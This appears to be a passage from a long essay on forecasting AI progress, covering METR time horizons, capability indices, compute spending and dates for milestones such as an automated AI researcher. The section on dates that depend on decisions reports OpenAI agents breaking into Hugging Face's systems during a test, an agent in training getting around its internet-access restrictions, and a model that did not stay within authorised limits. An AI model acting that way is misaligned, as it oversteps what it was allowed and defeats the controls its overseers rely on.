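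The curve's ceiling is a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the tasks METR was using then, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling must be roughly 210 minutes. If a curve with that ceiling and inflection point also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it puts GPT-4's horizon at under half a minute. METR had measured it at more than five minutes, but an error of five minutes barely affects a fit of this kind.

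Later models scored above the ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the data and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its interval included the 210-minute ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the newer tasks, in results METR posted 11 days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The change of tasks can't explain the gap, because if the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did when METR changed the tasks, it would still be only about five and a half hours.

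Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities:

**horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)**

The forecast combines base ability, which is what a language model can do without extended reasoning, with reasoning ability, which is set to zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. A doubling time of 196 days would have brought the time horizon to about six hours by July, but at least two models had already passed that by May. If reasoning ability levels off, it will do so at a higher level than this fit implies.

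The bad forecast doesn't refute the idea behind the model. Like Kurzweil, the model treats growth as a chain of S-curves, but it doesn't assume that a new technique will always arrive, and growth stops if none does. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of logistic curves multiplied together, but in their version the percentage growth rate can only fall, because every curve's own growth rate falls. The rate METR measured rose after 2024. The fitted model can allow for this because it adds reasoning partway through. That amounts to stating that a breakthrough occurred, and the model can't predict when another will.

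METR says on its results page that it doesn't fit logistic curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because with only the left-hand side of an S-curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a fair objection to any particular ceiling, including this one, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have proved a plateau. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they offer an alternative to show how fragile the forecasts are.

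### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examine how time horizons are measured rather than the shape of their growth curve. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI systems.

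They gave each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and modelled the chance of success from the gap between the two, as examiners do to compare pupils who answered different questions. They then related difficulty to the time a task takes people, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and METR's chart shows them as equal steps.

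To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. On average, their models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same estimates.

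Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the growth METR observed. Their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method uses a system's results on every task, so the flat stretch has little effect on where it places the system. The chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures the human time on its axis.

The flat stretch is more worrying for extrapolation. The 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, so we can't tell from them how difficulty rises with human time beyond that. METR's November update added longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't cover them. If another flat stretch lies ahead, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. A steep stretch would make the chart appear to stall while systems kept getting better.

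### The same progress as a straight line

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Nguyen and Fithian's method, the index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the pattern of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. Its unit has no meaning outside the index. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but assigning them 0 and 1 would have produced the same predictions about which models pass which tests.

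The best score on the index has risen roughly linearly, at about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November figures. This linear rise is consistent with a time horizon that doubles every few months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points, it is one every 3.7 months. At the 14-point rate, a system that starts with an 80% horizon of one hour would reach seven hours after a year and 49 after two.

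Progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure, and neither measure has a better claim to show the real rate. Raising 2 to the power of the score turns a straight line into an exponential, and taking logarithms does the reverse. In chess, an older example, computer speed grew exponentially while ratings rose by a steady number of points a year.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, Lewis argues, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that it is slowing down. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

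Lewis's argument is right about capability in general, but a forecaster doesn't always need to measure general capability. Hours of human work are a real unit, and "the horizon on these tasks doubled in four months" is either true or false. A trend on any scale is useful for forecasting if it has been regular and the forecaster can say what level matters. Lewis's argument does rule out inferring "AI became 17 times more capable" from "the horizon grew 17-fold in a year".

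A change of pace depends less on the choice of scale, provided everyone keeps using the same one. In November 2026, METR reported a large acceleration. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Progress on Anthropic's internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If progress on such an index speeds up, the time horizon is growing faster than exponentially.

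The figure warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders must largely rely on METR's judgment. METR warns that the index measures easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% higher than Epoch's 14.

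In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of growth before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but few people have seen the data on those models. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but no clear acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models work without outside tools.

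### Progress on work inside the laboratories

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard, such as unclear instructions and results that only a colleague can judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two are very rough estimates made by fitting a METR-style success curve to those figures, which provide only two points per month.

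| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon would take over a year and a half to double. The two differ because agents' success rate rose most on the longer tasks and not much on the shorter, easier ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

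Naam uses the 80% horizon, which he puts at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Horizons inferred from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply. That seems right at 80% reliability, but the evidence for a slowdown at 50% is weak. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on its own tasks. OpenAI's figures are an early sign that this may not hold for real work, although its researchers may also have started giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

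### Computing and spending

Growth in AI performance has depended on exponentially growing inputs. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In the same year, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If computation grew 4.5-fold a year, higher spending accounts for somewhat more than half of the doublings in computation, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

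Computation growing at that rate doubles every five and a half months, and METR's long-run time horizon doubles every six and a half. These similar rates don't show that one causes the other, because any two exponential trends fit each other well, as production and cost do in Wright's law. Training methods also improved over the same period, and researchers needed more computation to find and test the improvements.

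Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring the cost of a single run to $80 billion by 2032 and over $6 trillion by 2037, about a twentieth of the world's current annual output. If spending levelled off and computation kept getting cheaper at the same rate, the computation used in the largest runs would double about every 13 months. If the time horizon kept growing in step with computation, its doubling time would rise from six and a half months to about 15 months. Better methods could make up some of the difference, but many of them would have to come from research that also needs more computation.

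The fast growth since 2024 may not last. Developers had previously spent little computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. While it was a small share of their total computation, they could increase it much faster than the total. If it starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year relative to everything else, it overtakes the rest in two years, and afterwards it can grow only as fast as the total. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

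AI systems that help with research are another input, which METR thinks has become important. METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, since using AI for research costs money. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computation a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth rate continued for another twelve months, the cost would reach nearly $800,000 per researcher per day.

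METR saw no evidence that computing, data or algorithms would be a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times over 11 weeks.

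## Do AI trends tell us when a named milestone will arrive?

AI trends can give a rough date for a particular test result, but they are much less useful for predicting when AI will replace programmers or researchers. Nobody knows which test result those milestones correspond to, and forecasters who define them in similar ways can still disagree by more than 20 years. In 2026, developers also changed some dates by pausing training.

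### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose the milestone is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so L / x is 13.9 and the milestone is 3.8 doublings away. The table shows when it would arrive at each of METR's three doubling times. The last column repeats the calculation for 80% success, starting from the model's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings below 167 hours. All six dates are calculated from these figures and are not METR's forecasts.

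| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | February 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of doubling time changes the 50% date by 13 months and the 80% date by 25. For the 50% date, uncertainty about Opus 4.6 itself matters about as much as the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the middle doubling time, the milestone falls in November 2027 using the low figure and in July 2026, which has already passed, using the high one.

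A single new model can also change the dates. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April 2026. Starting from that figure makes the 80% dates three to ten months earlier.

The required horizon is debatable too. METR times people who are new to a project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times as fast. If the milestone is a month of an experienced employee's work, the required horizon could be ten times as long, which would add 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 21 months.

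### What would a 50% success rate mean?

A system with a 167-hour horizon would still fail at about half of the tasks that take a person a month. That matters less when the result is easy to check. If a program can check it in minutes, a company can retry the failures, though attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, three attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and repeating those would only have cost more.

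If nobody can check the work easily, errors accumulate. Suppose a project has four month-long stages, each building on the last, and nobody corrects mistakes. A system with a 50% chance of success at each stage would complete the project 6% of the time. At 80% per stage it would do so 41% of the time, and at 99%, 96% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

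A month-long task is also different from a month of work. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Many jobs consist largely of shorter tasks, so AI might do much of an employee's monthly work long before its horizon reaches 167 hours. But a system with that horizon might still be unable to do the job, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

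Some extrapolations don't name a milestone. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the trend in METR's 80% horizon at a seven-month doubling time and conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. But the trend covers only the length of tasks, and they add that it may not apply to real-world tasks.

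### What developers and forecasters expect

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, extends the time-horizon trend most directly. It assumes a doubling every four months and projects that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2026 manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. The arithmetic is right for a 50% success rate, at which a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 becomes 40 hours in September 2026 and 160 hours in May 2027. But Anthropic describes these as tasks that models can "reliably complete". At an 80% success rate, the same doubling time means the horizon does not reach one working week until October 2027 and two weeks until February 2028.

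Anthropic accepts that the curve could flatten, either because good judgement doesn't come from more computing power and data or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because everything it measures has kept improving, but continued improvement is weak evidence against an S-curve.

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one,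 because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

The shorter doubling time has the larger effect of those two changes. Going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, so shortening each one by six weeks saves 16 months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one saves only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Even with both changes, a constant four-month doubling time reaches one year in about September 2029. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median therefore requires the trend to speed up. His group's model allows for that because it includes AI that helps build better AI.

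By August the group had become less confident in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The formula can't give a date without that number. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, because an automated coder should at least correspond to some very large speed-up.

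OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This date is a target, not an extrapolation from a trend. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met an earlier target on time. That target was an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and in October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help only 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours.

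Experts surveyed have given much later dates. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median forecast was 2050, assuming it happens this century. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones, by 2047. Both groups relied on judgement rather than a fitted curve.

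Different definitions explain part of the gap. An automated coder needs to program well, while the surveys asked about almost every profession or every task. But members of the AI Futures Project also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work. That milestone is at least as demanding as the one in the 2026 survey, so most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve.

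### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines sharply in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert that estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

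They used several methods to predict the date:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster staff believe AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
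| Their own model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. All the methods depend on the recent past, and several rely on reports from Anthropic or its staff, so one error could affect most of the dates. Kurzweil's dozens of curves had the same weakness.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Keeping only the simulations that match therefore bases the forecast on a small, unusually fast group. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong but haven't settled on the reason. They also got later dates when they required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

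METR would not rule out an overall rate of progress as low as 1.3 times the old rate or as high as 3 times. It adds that much of the evidence Anthropic kept confidential had several plausible interpretations. If the true figure is near the low end, the slower simulations that the forecasters discarded are more relevant than the ones they kept.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. For example, if a milestone requires four more years of progress at the old rate, it will take 3.1 years at a constant 1.3 times that rate, two years at twice the rate, and 16 months at three times the rate. It will take 15 months if the rate starts at twice the old one and doubles every year because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.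 The evidence available in November 2026 doesn't rule out any of these scenarios.

### How earlier AI forecasts have done

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%.

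The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the score depends on how they combined the results. Averaging categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published the lower figure because they consider it the better measure. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events forecast for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

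In November the same group calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. So *AI 2027* overestimated test results but, if METR is right, underestimated how much AI with those results would speed up research. A forecaster who had predicted the test scores perfectly would still have got the research speed-up wrong.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also expected less. According to Zvi, he had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Forecasts of general AI have moved even further. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. Nobody knows yet whether 2032 is right, but at least one of the two forecasts must be badly wrong.

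Benchmarks have often fallen faster than people expected:

- SWE-bench gives a model real software bugs to fix. Models went from low single-digit scores to solving nearly all of it in two years, according to Anthropic.
- CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always 15 months later.
- On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to nearly 98% in September 2026, although Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between.
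- On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, the best score on the organisers' standard setup rose from 0.5% to 63% in about six months.

Results like these led the Forecasting Research Institute to conclude that its typical expert was probably underestimating progress considerably.

Rapid saturation isn't strong evidence that progress is speeding up, though. A test can distinguish models only over a limited range of ability. Models below that range all score close to zero, and models above it all score close to 100%. Even steady improvement therefore produces a sudden jump in scores, and the scores before the jump give forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from.

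Mathematics also has milestones with no intermediate scores. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The goal was precisely defined, but there was no measure of partial progress to extrapolate. Rising benchmark scores were a good reason to expect AI to solve harder problems, but not to predict the year it would solve this one.

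### From test results to research

A benchmark can predict the automation of research only if its scores correspond to the work researchers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of AI's work inside their laboratories, and that work falls well short of the milestones.

Anthropic's most impressive results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. For example, the company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

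In another experiment, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

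Anthropic's evidence on judgement is much weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, then asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, these figures show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

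Estimates of how much AI helps are also smaller when they measure progress more directly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. By October, staff were estimating up to 12 times in informal polls, according to Infobae, but METR considered these very weak evidence. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

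In May, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. A forecast that extrapolates staff opinions has the same problems, which is a reason to be cautious about the mid-2028 date in the table.

Outside the laboratories, too, more code has not led to a proportional increase in software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

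The parts of a job that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole. If people still do a share h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

**overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)**

If people still do a quarter of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole job gets done about three times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only four times as fast. If people do only 5%, the limit is 20 times. Anthropic argues that choosing a direction takes up less than a tenth of the work, so progress can speed up greatly even if AI never learns to choose well. This is plausible for staff time, but experiments also take computing time, which writing code faster doesn't reduce.

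OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks in some areas of AI research. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and test models, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain serious mistakes.

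People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the initial training described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. That is a change between models released two months apart, but the evidence is a handful of people's recollections, which don't provide a measured rate to extrapolate.

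### Has Anthropic already passed a milestone?

Anthropic has defined one milestone by the pace of progress. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic is supposed to strengthen security and monitoring when that happens. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

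Even experts with access to Anthropic's data can't be sure whether the company has reached the milestone, although it is defined by a number. METR's central estimate for October is almost exactly at the threshold, but its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Others could reasonably disagree, because the answer depends on which earlier period they compare with and how much of the acceleration they attribute to AI. If METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone accounts for somewhat less than a doubling.

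### Dates that depend on decisions

In July 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until late August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

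These pauses were short. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month doubling, and far less than the uncertainty in any of the dates above. But a pause adds its full length to the wait however fast the trend is, so a two-year pause would delay the working-month milestone by more than switching from METR's fastest doubling time to its slowest. Nobody can predict from a fit to past horizons whether a company or government will order a pause.

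Forecasts can affect such decisions. The chip industry's roadmap helped suppliers keep to Moore's law, whereas Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If companies follow that advice and the milestone doesn't arrive, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast, which assumes no slowdown, would have been right. The conditions it predicts along the way can still be tested.

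### Is AI research as predictable as sequencing?

AI research has some of the five features that made genome sequencing predictable, depending on the milestone.

A sequencing laboratory could measure its target in bases, and METR could measure a 167-hour time horizon once it has enough tasks of that length. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to measure because the definition depends on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test that preference. OpenAI has come closest to measuring it. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If AI had reached the milestone, the answer should be 100%. Repeating the survey regularly could produce a useful trend, but so far there is only one result, and it is about a hypothetical trade.

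Unlike progress in sequencing, progress in AI is mostly not measured in the same unit as the target. Hours of programming, benchmark points and lines of code each measure something that a researcher does, but no agreed formula converts any of them into a share of research automated. OpenAI's success rates for agents on real research tasks come closer to measuring that share, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents.

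The method for reading DNA already worked before production began. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, and both are true of choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers may find a way to train judgement, or it may improve as a by-product of other training, but a manager could not schedule either.

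Many laboratories could sequence different parts of the genome at once. AI agents can also divide up work, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at a time. This helps most when the tasks don't depend on each other. But researchers often can't choose the next experiment until the last one has finished, and the largest training runs take months, so a thousand agents may all be waiting for the same result.

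Finally, the genome project's funders could get more sequence by buying more machines. AI companies can buy more computing, and OpenAI's heaviest users each spent about $23,000 a day on agents in October, twice as much as in September. On tasks that a program can check, the money pays for more attempts and more training. If only an experienced researcher can judge the work, spending more also gives that researcher more to read.
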